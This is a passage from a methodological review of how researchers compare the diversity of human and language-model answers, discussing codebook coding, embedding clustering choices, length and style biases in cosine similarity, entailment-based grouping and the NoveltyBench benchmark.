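| Themes per answer | 1 | 4 |
| Effective number, every theme counted | 5 | 5 |
| Effective number, first theme only | 5 | 1.65 |
| Effective number, each combination a group | 5 | 5 |
| Themes two answers share ÷ themes in either | 0 | 0.60 |

Each model answer covers more themes than a human answer, and the pooled model answers cover the same five themes as evenly as the human answers do. The model answers also resemble each other far more, because each names four of the five themes, so any two share at least three. Another model answer therefore mostly repeats earlier ones and adds less new content than another person's answer would.

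The drone survey shows a similar pattern. One question asked how drone operators should handle people's data. Xu and Malkin compared the answers of 46 participants whom they suspected of using a language model with those of 153 whom they did not. The suspected answers had a median of 4 themes and 31 words, against 1 theme and 12 words for the others. Yet the suspected answers were more alike, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.535 between their embeddings, compared with 0.347 for the others. Their Jaccard similarity, which divides what two answers share by everything that either contains, was also higher, at 0.125 versus 0.099.

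Xu and Malkin describe the suspected answers as covering more themes but expressing them in more similar ways. However, the median counts themes within an answer, so it would be 4 even if every suspected answer listed the same four. Determining which pool had the greater spread of themes would require knowing how often each theme occurred in each pool. Part of the higher similarity may also come from the long lists, as in the example. The pools did differ in content, since unflagged participants asked for deletion of their data nearly three times as often as suspected ones (29.6% against 11.1%), although their answers usually contained a single theme.

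It is uncertain how far this result applies to models in general, because nobody observed which answers a model wrote. The researchers flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who said they had used a model. The second rule could flag someone who drafts answers in another program, and all three would miss someone who retypes a model's answer. A flagged participant may also have used a model only to polish their own opinion.

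The recruitment site is a bigger problem, because comparing suspected model text with human text is nearly the same as comparing two sites. Based on the flagging rates for each survey, about 41 of the 46 suspected participants came from Mechanical Turk, while about 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Also, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them worked together. If a few people submitted many answers with the same model and prompt, those answers would be alike for that reason too.

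The survey also suggests that hiding the source from coders only partly guards against bias. Two raters judged how likely each response was to be model-written, and 80% of the participants they suspected had also met the flagging rules. Coders who can guess the source may unknowingly apply a category more generously to one kind of text.

### Material that is easy or hard to code

Coders rarely disagree about some kinds of answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ten models to write about well-known members of a profession, such as a computer scientist or a poet, and to prove mathematical statements. Two of the researchers independently annotated 100 outputs, half from each task, and agreed on 98. After they discussed the other two, their labels for all 100 matched those of the language model that did the full annotation.

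The coder here only had to find a name or pick a proof strategy from a list, and changes in style don't affect these labels. When Kirsten and colleagues raised one model's temperature, its prose about a well-known chemist changed, but the chemist was still Antoine Lavoisier. All 100 outputs came from models, so the result doesn't show that coders would do equally well on human answers, which may contain half-remembered names or incomplete proofs.

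High agreement between coders on how to group proofs also doesn't establish how broad each group should be. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and whoever writes the list of strategies decides which proofs are variants of one idea. With a long enough list, two versions of Euclid's argument could count as different strategies.

Names are harder to group when they refer to someone in the respondent's own life. As an attention check, Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would choose to have dinner with, and sorted the answers into 11 categories. The most common category was personal connections among the unflagged participants, with 39.9% of answers, and scientists among the suspected ones, with 16 of 46, or about 35%. The top category's share was therefore slightly larger for the unflagged participants. But two people who answer "my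 grandmother" mean different women, while the six suspected participants who chose Alan Turing all meant the same man. If coders count each relative or friend as a separate guest, the personal connections category splits into dozens of groups, and the unflagged answers would probably look much more varied than the suspected ones.

The pools can differ even on a question with one right answer. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of the suspected participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". Coders might put all of these answers in one category if the codebook is meant to capture knowledge of shapes, but would separate them if it is meant to capture vocabulary.

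Opinions and reasons are even harder to code. In the dating study, both student assistants matched the researchers' codes on only 55.6% of the answers, and neither did on 17%, even though the median answer was 11 words long and the students worked from written instructions with examples. Much of the difficulty seems to be deciding what a respondent meant. One respondent wrote "I would date a republican I don't care for political parties", which sounds like a plain yes, but then added a requirement of common sense, so the researchers coded the answer as dependent on the situation.

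### Language models as coders

Applying a finished codebook to thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun using language models for it. In early 2026, Hudde and Taflinger tested eight models with the same instructions as the students. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the researchers' coding, with a kappa of 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.71. GPT-5.2 also did significantly better than both students, but GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4 did considerably worse. Adding 200 hand-coded answers to each request improved every model except GPT-5 nano, with the largest gains on answers on which the human coders had disagreed.

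These scores measure how closely coding matches that of the two researchers who devised the scheme, so a model that outscores the students is closer to the researchers' reading, including any quirks in it. A model's coding can also vary between runs. When the researchers ran GPT-5.2 three times on the same answers, any two runs agreed on 92% to 94% of them.

To see whether the errors changed any conclusions, Hudde and Taflinger used an experiment from the same survey, in which respondents rated fictional dating profiles, some of which showed a political affiliation. They tested whether the coded answers predicted how much less respondents liked a profile from the other party. The drop was large for respondents coded as unwilling, moderate for those coded as situational, and very small for those coded as willing. The estimates were almost identical whether the codes came from the researchers,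 the students or the models, and even the mid-range models did well.

That is good evidence for studies that relate broad opinions to behaviour, but weaker evidence for measurements of spread. The test used only the four broad categories, so a model could confuse two reasons for being unwilling without affecting the result. The same mistake would affect a count over 15 codes. The study also wasn't designed to compare human answers with model-written ones, so it can't show whether a model codes both equally well.

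Coding errors can distort a measure of spread even when they are random. Suppose all 100 answers in one pool belong to a single category, and a coder misplaces ten of them, two in each of five other categories. The effective number of groups rises from 1 to 1.63. In a second pool that is evenly spread over the six categories, random errors at the same rate cancel out, and the effective number stays at about 6. The errors therefore narrow the measured gap between the two pools. Systematic errors can instead make a pool look less varied, for example if a coder puts every answer about political arguments under differences in values.

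## Grouping by embedding similarity

Embeddings let a researcher group thousands of answers without writing a codebook. Software embeds each answer, calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, and puts similar answers together. A pool of 200 answers has 19,900 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. The researcher still has to decide how finely to divide the answers, usually by choosing a single number.

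### Linking answers above a threshold

The simplest method links two answers if their similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.7. Two answers belong to the same group if they are linked directly or through a chain of other answers. These groups are called connected components. An answer with no links is a group of its own. Raising the threshold removes links, so it can split groups but never merge them. The groupings at different thresholds are therefore nested, and the grouping rule for entropy applies to them.

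The same threshold can mean very different things with different embedding models, also called encoders. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared random pairs of Reddit comments. The average similarity was 0.924 with an encoder called DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. A threshold of 0.7 would put nearly all the comments into one group with DeBERTa and would link very few of them with mpnet. (Developers trained BGE and mpnet to compare sentences, but not DeBERTa.)

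Researchers can instead derive the threshold from the answers. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, nine models each gave 1,000 answers to each of two prompts, one about uses of language models and one about a language model's dream job. The researchers measured the distances between each answer and its ten nearest neighbours from the same model, then pooled the distances from all the models and used the median as the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers formed 696 groups for the first prompt and 133 for the second, while a small Llama model's answers formed 428 and 770.

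The researchers also tried three other thresholds. For six of the models, the number of groups already seen stayed at 20% to 25% of the number they estimated each model could produce. But this ratio could stay level even if both numbers changed a great deal, so it doesn't show that the counts or the models' rankings were stable.

A threshold derived from the data depends on which pools the researcher includes. If the threshold is the median distance between neighbours, adding a very repetitive model lowers it, and the answers in the other pools split into finer groups. Giving each pool its own threshold would be worse, because it would remove much of the difference the researcher wants to measure. If the median is 0.40 for people and 0.10 for a model, and each pool uses its own median, half of the neighbour distances fall within the threshold in both pools.

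### Chains of similar answers

Similarity above a threshold doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Consider three invented answers about AI:

- A: "Robots will take our jobs."
- B: "Robots will take our jobs and watch us at work."
- C: "Bosses will use it to watch us at work."

Suppose the similarity is 0.60 for answers A and B, 0.50 for B and C, and 0.20 for A and C. With a threshold of 0.45, A links to B and B links to C, so all three form one group even though A and C have little in common. Without B, A and C would be two groups. An additional answer can therefore reduce the number of groups, which can't happen when coders apply a fixed codebook.

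Agglomerative clustering gives the researcher more control over such chains. It starts with every answer in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until no two are similar enough. The researcher sets the granularity by choosing the similarity at which joining stops or the number of groups to keep. The researcher also chooses a linkage, a rule for measuring the similarity of two groups. Single linkage uses their most similar pair of answers and gives the same groups as threshold linking. Complete linkage uses their least similar pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. In the example, A and B join first. C has an average similarity of 0.35 to them and a lowest similarity of 0.20, so average and complete linkage both keep it separate, giving two groups.

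The choice of linkage can decide which pool looks more varied. Suppose six people's answers form a longer chain, in which each answer shares a worry with the next. The similarity is 0.60 for answers 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. It is 0.50 for answers 2 and 3 and for 4 and 5, and 0.20 for every other pair. A model gives three near-copies of one answer and three of another, with a similarity of 0.90 within each set and 0.20 between the sets. With a threshold of 0.45, the results are:

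| Linkage | People's groups | Model's groups | Effective number, people | Effective number, model | More varied side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 6 | 3, 3 | 1 | 2 | Model |
| Average | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | People |
| Complete | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | People |

Average and complete linkage can also produce different groups. If the threshold falls to 0.25, average linkage joins two of the people's three pairs, which leaves groups of 4 and 2 and an effective number of 1.89, slightly below the model's. Complete linkage still puts the people's answers in three groups.

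Chains are a particular risk when answers contain several ideas, because an answer with two ideas can link an answer that contains only the first to one that contains only the second. Splitting answers into single claims before embedding them removes some of these links.

### k-means and density clustering

In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The software places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each answer to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its answers. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A larger k gives finer groups, but the groups for k = 11 may not be subdivisions of those for k = 10. Different starting positions for the centres can also produce different groups.

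K-means has to run on the human and model answers together. If a researcher runs it separately on each pool with k = 10, both pools will have ten groups, even if the model's ten are only paraphrases of two ideas. When the pools share one set of ten groups, the answers in a narrow pool can all fall into a few of them.

Density clustering finds regions where many answers lie close together, separated by sparser regions. A common version is HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise). It first increases the distances around isolated answers, then builds a tree of groups by single linkage. It ignores branches with fewer answers than a minimum size and, by default, keeps the branches that persist over the widest range of densities. The minimum size is the main control over granularity. With a minimum of five, an idea that only four people mention can't form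 a group. The number of neighbours used to estimate density also affects how readily the method treats an answer as isolated.

HDBSCAN labels answers that lie outside every dense region as "noise" and assigns them to no group. These answers cause the same difficulty as the "other" category in a codebook. Suppose HDBSCAN finds two groups of five among twenty human answers and labels the remaining ten as noise, while a model's twenty answers fall into groups of 8, 7 and 5. The model's effective number is 2.95. The effective number for the human answers is 2 if the researcher drops the noise, 2.83 if the noise counts as one group, and 8.94 if each noise answer counts as its own group. Unusual answers are the most likely to be labelled noise, so this choice matters most for the pool that has more unusual answers.

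### How style and length affect the groups

All these methods assume that answers with the same meaning have embeddings that lie close together. But a text's embedding also depends on its length, wording and formality. A model's different ideas may therefore lie too close together if it writes every answer in the same style, and people's answers may lie too far apart if they express one idea in very different styles.

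A simplified calculation shows how this can spoil a grouping. Suppose an embedding has one part for content and another for style, at right angles to each other, and that the style part makes up a share s of the embedding's squared length. The cosine similarity of two answers is then

similarity = (1 − s) × (similarity of content) + s × (similarity of style)

Suppose style has weight s = 0.4 and content has weight 0.6. Two model answers with different ideas (content similarity 0.3) in an identical style (style similarity 1) have an overall similarity of 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58. Two human answers with the same idea (0.9) in unrelated styles (0) have an overall similarity of 0.54 + 0 = 0.54. A threshold of 0.56 would therefore merge the model's two ideas and split the single human idea. No threshold groups both pairs correctly, because any threshold low enough to merge the human answers would also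 merge the model's.

Real embeddings don't separate neatly into style and meaning. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines word sequences that recur in model writing and concludes that the two can't be cleanly separated, because longer sequences carry content as well as tone. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) provides direct evidence that style affects how widely embeddings scatter, using texts that keep one topic while their style changes. In French texts based on the writer Raymond Queneau, differences in stylistic features correlated modestly with differences in scatter, with reported correlations of 0.36 or less in absolute value.

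Length is easier to isolate, because a researcher can shorten a text without changing its author or topic. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. They calculated the average similarity between comments at each length.

| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

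With mpnet, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend. Mpnet is therefore nearly insensitive to length, while BGE is sensitive to it, even though both encoders were trained to compare sentences.

Liu and Shu explain the effect with an identity. If s is the sum of n embeddings, each of length 1, their average pairwise similarity is

H = (s · s − n) / (n(n − 1))

For a large pool, this is almost the squared length of the average embedding. Anything the embeddings all share lengthens the average and so raises H. With DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments lay closer to a common direction, so lengthening the comments raised their similarity regardless of their topic.

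The effect of length was large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu had reported that comments by conservative users became more alike after late 2022, while those by left-leaning users changed much less. In the new analysis, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either political side. The substitutes matched the originals only in length, yet they reproduced 81% of the difference between the two sides. When the researchers sorted comments into five length bands and compared only those in the same band, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of the three encoders.

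The study compared these online forum comments across periods and political groups, not between people and models, but a difference in length between human and model answers should affect the measure in the same way. Model answers are often longer, which would make them look less varied with an encoder like BGE. The suspected model answers in Xu and Malkin's drone survey were much longer than the others, so length may have contributed to their higher cosine similarity.

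Changes of subject within a text may crowd embeddings together more than length itself does. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes an experiment that built longer texts by repeating a sentence, joining sentences in their original order, or joining them at random. In a collection of scientific text, the embeddings crowded together slowly with repetition, faster with sentences in order, and fastest with random sentences. The paper attributes this crowding mainly to the changes of subject and to the way encoders average over a text's words. If so, a model answer that covers four themes would be more affected than an equally long answer that develops one.

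*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) compares the embeddings of 4,410 texts with their lengths and finds no correlation strong enough to change cosine similarity materially. However, it looked at whether shorter summaries and paraphrases stay close to their originals, while Liu and Shu asked whether unrelated texts move closer together as they get longer. Both results can therefore be right, and the encoders may also differ.

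A common correction is to subtract the average embedding from every answer and rescale the results to length 1. Liu and Shu warn that this can introduce new errors. When they applied it to a well-known story-writing experiment, it reversed a real effect. Comparing answers of similar length is safer if both pools contain enough of them.

### Rephrasing product ideas in one style

Another way to test for style bias is to rewrite all the answers in the same style and measure them again. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, did this with ideas for products that college students could buy for less than about $50. They drew 200 human ideas at random from those that 50 MBA students had submitted in a 2021 course, before language models were in wide use. An early 2023 version of GPT-4 generated 100 ideas from the students' prompt alone (zero-shot)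 and another 100 when also given six successful student ideas from earlier classes (few-shot).

The researchers embedded each idea with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and calculated its average similarity to the other ideas in its pool. The averages were 0.221 for the students' ideas, 0.414 for GPT-4's zero-shot ideas and 0.428 for its few-shot ideas. But the pools also differed in style. Students used the first person, rhetorical questions, exclamations and slang, while GPT-4 wrote uniform third-person descriptions.

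They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas, including GPT-4's, in the neutral voice of a product listing. Each request included two real GPT-4 ideas from outside the pools as style examples. They told the model not to use questions, exclamations or the first person, and not to add features or omit content. Each rewrite had to be within five words of the original's length, and the software retried up to twice when one was not.

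| Comparison with people | Gap before rewriting | Gap after rewriting | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.193 | 0.154 | 80% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.207 | 0.186 | 90% |

Adjusting for word count reduced the remaining gaps only slightly, to 0.149 and 0.177. The original descriptions were similar in length, averaging 63 words for students and about 70 for GPT-4. Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that most of the gap reflects the ideas' content, and that the students' more varied style may explain the 10% to 20% that disappeared.

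That conclusion depends on the rewriting having removed the students' style without changing their ideas. If some human style survived, part of the remaining gap is still stylistic. This is plausible, because *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports that, in a test with thirteen encoders, traces of an author's style persisted in embeddings after a language model rewrote the text. The rewriting could also have made the students' ideas more conventional along with their prose, in which case the test would understate the true gap in content. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* cites a 2026 study in which models asked to edit human writing changed the argument as well as the style.

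The researchers checked for lost content by measuring the similarity between each idea's embeddings before and after rewriting. But this check uses the same encoder whose sensitivity to style is in doubt, so a low score could mean that the idea changed or only that its style did. Having human readers try to match each rewritten idea to its original would be a more independent check.

The result also concerns average similarity, which doesn't determine the number of groups. An average of about 0.41 could come from 100 distinct ideas, with a similarity of 0.41 between every pair. It could also come from five ideas that each appear 20 times, with a similarity of 0.90 between repeats and 0.30 between different ideas. With a threshold of 0.60, the first pool has 100 groups and the second has five. The share of the gap that remains after rewriting could therefore be quite different once the ideas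 are grouped.

Style could also matter more for newer models, because the diversity gap between them and people is smaller. Terwiesch and colleagues report a diversity score (1 minus average similarity) of 0.773 for people and 0.756 for an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. That gap of 0.017 is less than half of the 0.039 that rewriting removed from the zero-shot gap. If the students' more varied style widened the gap with GPT-4 Turbo by a similar amount, their lead in content could disappear or reverse. This is untested, because the rewriting test covered only the ideas from the original GPT-4.

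### Essays compared for meaning and style

A researcher can also keep the same texts and change the encoder. *emb-diversity* did this with essays and found people and models almost equally varied in meaning but far apart in style. Its semantic encoder, mpnet, was nearly insensitive to length in Liu and Shu's test, so a difference in length is unlikely to have hidden a large gap in how much meaning varied.

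The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items from their similarities without assigning them to groups, shows the same pattern. With the semantic encoder, it was 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With the style encoder, it was 3.3 for people and 1.57 for models. People's score was slightly higher than models' for meaning and about twice as high for style.

The near-tie in meaning is largely due to how the researchers chose the essays. They took 826 essays from each side, one for each of the same 826 writing tasks. Essays on different tasks almost always differ in subject, whoever wrote them. With only one essay per task, the comparison couldn't show whether writers on either side repeat themselves when they answer the same question.

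There is reason to think that the models repeated themselves. Gehring and Paaßen (2025) built the essay collection for *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, to test software that detects model writing. For one part of the collection, they needed five essays per task and found that repeating the same task description gave highly similar model essays, so they had a model paraphrase the description four times to get more distinct ones. A comparison with one essay per task can't detect this repetition.

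Even with five essays per task, an average over the whole pool would hardly show that a model's essays on the same task are more alike than people's. With 15 tasks and five essays on each, every essay has 74 possible partners, and only four of them are on the same task. If essays on the same task have a similarity of 0.9 for the model and 0.6 for people, and essays on different tasks have 0.15 for both, the overall averages differ by only about 0.016. The difference within a task is 0.3, nearly twenty times as large. To compare answers to the same question, a researcher has to measure the spread within each question first and then average over the questions.

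The essay result shows how much the encoder matters. A researcher who used the style encoder on these essays would report that people were far more varied than models, and nearly all of that gap would reflect how the essays were written. The result does not show that style would explain a gap on a single question. For the product ideas, where everyone answered one brief, most of the gap remained after rewriting, and style seems to explain a tenth to a fifth of it. Both figures could differ for another task or encoder.

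## Grouping by entailment and by usefulness to the reader

An embedding can place contradictory answers close together. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 correct answers so that only the key fact was wrong. In one example, Alfred Wallace replaced Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. A general-purpose encoder gave the correct and rewritten answers an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The average was only 0.36 between correct full sentences and the same answers given as bare names, such as "Paris". A similarity threshold low enough to group most of these equivalent answers would also group nearly all of the correct answers with their false rewrites.

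A researcher can have a model judge directly whether two answers are equivalent, instead of measuring their similarity. The model can check whether each answer entails the other, or whether a reader who has seen one would gain anything from the other.

### The two-way entailment algorithm

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced two-way entailment grouping in 2023 as part of semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use the same basic procedure:

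1. The first answer starts a group and represents it.
2. The software compares the next answer with a representative of each existing group.
3. A model judges, ideally in the context of the question, whether the new answer entails the representative and whether the representative entails the new answer.
4. If both are true, the new answer joins that group. If no group qualifies, the answer starts a new one.
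5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until every answer has a group.

The judge is often a small classifier trained on pairs of sentences that carry one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, which saw the question and two possible answers and replied with one of the same three labels. The question matters because "Paris" makes no claim until the reader knows what it answers. (McCabe and colleagues nevertheless left the question out of their main classifier, which performed about as well as a language model and cost less.)

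Semantic entropy was a tool for spotting answers that a model may have made up. If a model gives ten answers with the same meaning, it is probably more certain than if it gives ten with different meanings. All the answers come from one model, and researchers often instruct it to reply in a single brief but complete sentence, so the answers have much the same form. Comparisons of people with models usually lack this uniformity, because people may type one word where a model writes a paragraph.

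### Why longer answers split into more groups

"I'd sleep, because I never get enough rest" entails "I'd sleep", but the reverse isn't true, since the short answer gives no reason. Strict two-way entailment therefore puts them in different groups. It also separates two answers that propose sleep for different reasons, because neither entails the other.

Suppose six people say what they would do with a spare hour. Three write "sleep", two write "read" and one writes "watch TV". A model gives six answers, all of which propose sleep, each for a different reason. The result depends on the rule for joining a group:

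| Rule | People's groups | Model's groups | Effective number, people | Effective number, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 3, 2, 1 | six groups of 1 | 2.75 | 6 |
| One-way entailment, people's answers first | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2.75 | 1 |
| One-way entailment, model's answers first | 3, 2, 1 | six groups of 1 | 2.75 | 6 |
| Core claims only, then two-way entailment | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2.75 | 1 |

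One-way entailment lets an answer join a group if either the answer or the group's representative entails the other. This solves the problem here only if a bare "sleep" already represents a group when the software processes the model's answers. If the software processes the model's answers first, or groups them alone, each starts its own group because it gives a different reason from the earlier ones.

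One-way entailment also gives vague answers too much influence. "I'd relax" follows from "I'd sleep", "I'd take a bath" and "I'd read in bed". If "I'd relax" represents the first group, all three answers join that group, so one vague answer causes different ideas to be grouped together by theme.

A safer remedy is to first reduce every answer to its core claim, for example by having a language model write down only the activity each answer names. Two-way entailment then compares texts of similar length. But this works only when the question makes clear what the core claim is. If the question had been why people value their free time, the reasons would be the answers, and removing them would erase the variety the researcher wanted to measure.

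Hoche and colleagues measured how much differences in length affect a standard entailment classifier. For each factual question, they sampled 20 answers from a model, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair was "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. Across 1,000 pairs, the classifier's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29.

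The extra detail explains why the short answer doesn't entail the long one, but it can't explain the whole result. If the two directions average 0.29, the direction that should hold, from long to short, averaged at most 0.58. The scores are probably low partly because classifiers learn from complete sentences and handle fragments badly. When the researchers compared full-sentence answers with bare reference answers, the score was 0.27.

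These tests used model answers and reference answers to factual questions, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a survey. But survey respondents also write fragments, and models also add detail. The bias would usually make a wordy model look more varied than it is. It can also inflate the spread of human answers if some people write "sleep" and others give long explanations.

Hoche and colleagues' solution is an encoder that reads each answer together with its question, trained to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect answers farther away. It scored the pairs of short and long answers at 0.80 and the pairs of sentences and bare names at 0.57. Substituting it into existing methods for flagging wrong answers improved performance in 120 of 126 comparisons.

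Their evidence, however, is about detecting errors, and the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That assumption is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but fails for "List a capital city in Africa", which has dozens of different correct answers. It has no clear meaning for a question about how to spend a spare hour. An encoder for open questions would need training pairs based on a different definition of equivalence.

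### Order and chains

In logic, if answers A and B entail each other, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. A model's judgments don't always follow this rule. Even with a perfect judge, A and C may not be equally useful to the reader when each is as useful as B, because the small differences between A and B and between B and C can add up.

Take three more answers about the spare hour:

- A: "I'd read a novel."
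- B: "I'd read a novel in the bath."
- C: "I'd take a long bath."

Suppose the judge accepts A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but rejects A and C. If the software reads B first, B represents the group and A and C both join it. If it reads A or C first, there are two groups. So two of the six possible orders give one group and four give two, even though the judgment on each pair is the same in every order.

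A researcher can remove this dependence on order by having the model judge every pair and using connected components as the groups. The three answers then always form a single group. But this method causes more chaining, as single linkage does with embeddings. If 50 answers express one idea and 50 express another, 2,500 pairs combine an answer from each. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of these pairs creates about 25 false links, and one is enough to merge the groups. The risk is greater in larger pools because they contain more pairs.

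Connected components would make one-way entailment work in the earlier example, because "sleep" would link to all six model answers regardless of order. But an answer such as "sleep, then read" would link the answers about sleeping to those about reading, putting them all in one group.

A researcher who keeps the step-by-step method can shuffle the human and model answers together so that one source doesn't supply all the representatives. Repeating the grouping with several shuffles also shows how much the effective numbers depend on the order of the answers.

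### Agreement with groups made by a person

McCabe and colleagues compared entailment and embedding groupings with groups made by a person. With the help of GPT-4 Turbo, they wrote 131 questions, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, that each had several acceptable short answers. GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The embedding methods were HDBSCAN and DBSCAN, an older density method that counts answers as neighbours if they are within one fixed distance of each other, called the radius.

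Three scores compare each automatic grouping with the annotator's. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. The Fowlkes–Mallows index ignores pairs that are apart in both. It is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of the software's joined pairs that the annotator also joined, and the share of the annotator's joined pairs that the software also joined. Normalized mutual information measures how much knowing an answer's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other. All three scores are 1 when the groupings are identical.

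For questions on which the annotator found more than one group, the average scores were:

| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, small classifier | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
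| HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Entailment scores highest on mutual information and pairwise agreement, but DBSCAN with a small radius comes very close and scores higher on the Fowlkes–Mallows index. Entailment has the practical advantage of needing no radius. A researcher without human-made groups to check against could easily have chosen a radius of 0.15, which gives much worse results.

The scores also differ in how well they reveal a loss of spread. Suppose the annotator divides ten answers into groups of 8, 1 and 1, with an effective number of 1.89, and the software puts all ten in one group. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is 0.79, because the annotator also grouped together 28 of the software's 45 pairs, but normalized mutual information is 0. In a study of spread, it would help to also report the effective number under both groupings, since a high agreement score doesn't guarantee that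 the two numbers are close.

It is unclear how far this test applies to comparisons with people. The answers all came from one model, and none were written by people. They were also short, responded to questions with recognizable correct answers, and contained little of the elaboration that causes trouble for entailment.

### Functional equivalence in NoveltyBench

Grouping by entailment can separate answers whose differences hardly matter to a reader. Two stories with the same plot but different character names don't entail each other, yet someone who has read one may gain very little from the other. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the diversity of model answers, treats such stories as functionally equivalent. It counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other.

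Because the definition depends on what the user wants, the same difference can count for one prompt but not another. For example, a new character name adds little to a story, but it is a new answer if the user wanted name suggestions.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers as equivalent or different. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier and the other 100 to test it. The classifier matched the labels better than word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE did. The paper credits the annotation to one of the researchers, so the labels may largely reflect one person's sense of what is useful.

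The main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79%, while an appendix gives 71.0%. Both report an F1 score of 0.811, which combines the share of the classifier's matches that are right with the share of true matches that it finds. The higher accuracy is probably correct, because a rounded F1 of 0.811 is possible if the classifier judged 79 of 100 pairs correctly, including 45 true matches, but not if it judged 71 correctly.

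To group the answers, the software compares each new one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group and adds it to the first group that the classifier accepts. The random choice adds another source of variation. In the example about novels and baths, even a fixed order of A, B, C can produce either one group or two, depending on whether C is compared with A or B.

Random errors by the classifier narrow the measured gap between pools, as random errors by human coders do. If the classifier misjudged 20% of pairs at random, whether or not they were equivalent, ten equivalent answers would form about 2 groups on average, and ten that all differ would form about 5.5. The gap between the most repetitive and most varied pools possible would shrink from 9 groups to about 3.5.

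The real errors must affect the results less than this, because the average number of groups in ten answers varied more between models than random errors would allow. Over all 1,100 prompts in the benchmark, it ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B. But the errors probably still make it difficult to distinguish a model that averages 2 groups from one that always repeats itself.

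### How NoveltyBench compares people with models

The human answers cover only the 100 prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves, which ask for random choices, facts with many possible answers, creative writing and opinions. Eight of the researchers answered every prompt. All eight worked or studied at one university, so Zhang and colleagues consider the diversity of their answers a rough lower bound for people in general. They report that even this group gave more varied answers than most leading models.

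For a direct comparison, the researchers took eight answers per prompt from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all since superseded. Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to be original increased the variety of answers only slightly. The models roughly matched the human level when the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. This task differs slightly from the human one, because the eight people didn't have to avoid each other's answers.

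People and models wrote their answers in very different forms, which weakens the comparison. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly, people wrote "Jumpy" or "Oolong", while GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist" and explained what the name evokes. The classifier was trained only on pairs of model answers, and the paper describes no separate test on human answers. The classifier might treat two bare names as more or less alike than two names with explanations.

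Readers can check the result for short factual answers without a classifier, because the paper prints answers to four of the prompts. For each prompt, the first five human answers listed are all different. Five GPT-4o answers to each prompt include three different names for the filly, two winners of the Fields Medal (a mathematics prize), four different rolls of an imaginary die, and one recommended car. These examples support the finding, although the researchers probably chose these prompts because they show the problem clearly. Reading the answers is less helpful for riddles and stories, where people could reasonably disagree about which answers are the same.

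A large number of groups doesn't mean that the answers are good. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a usefulness score, in which an answer counts only if it starts a new group:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ

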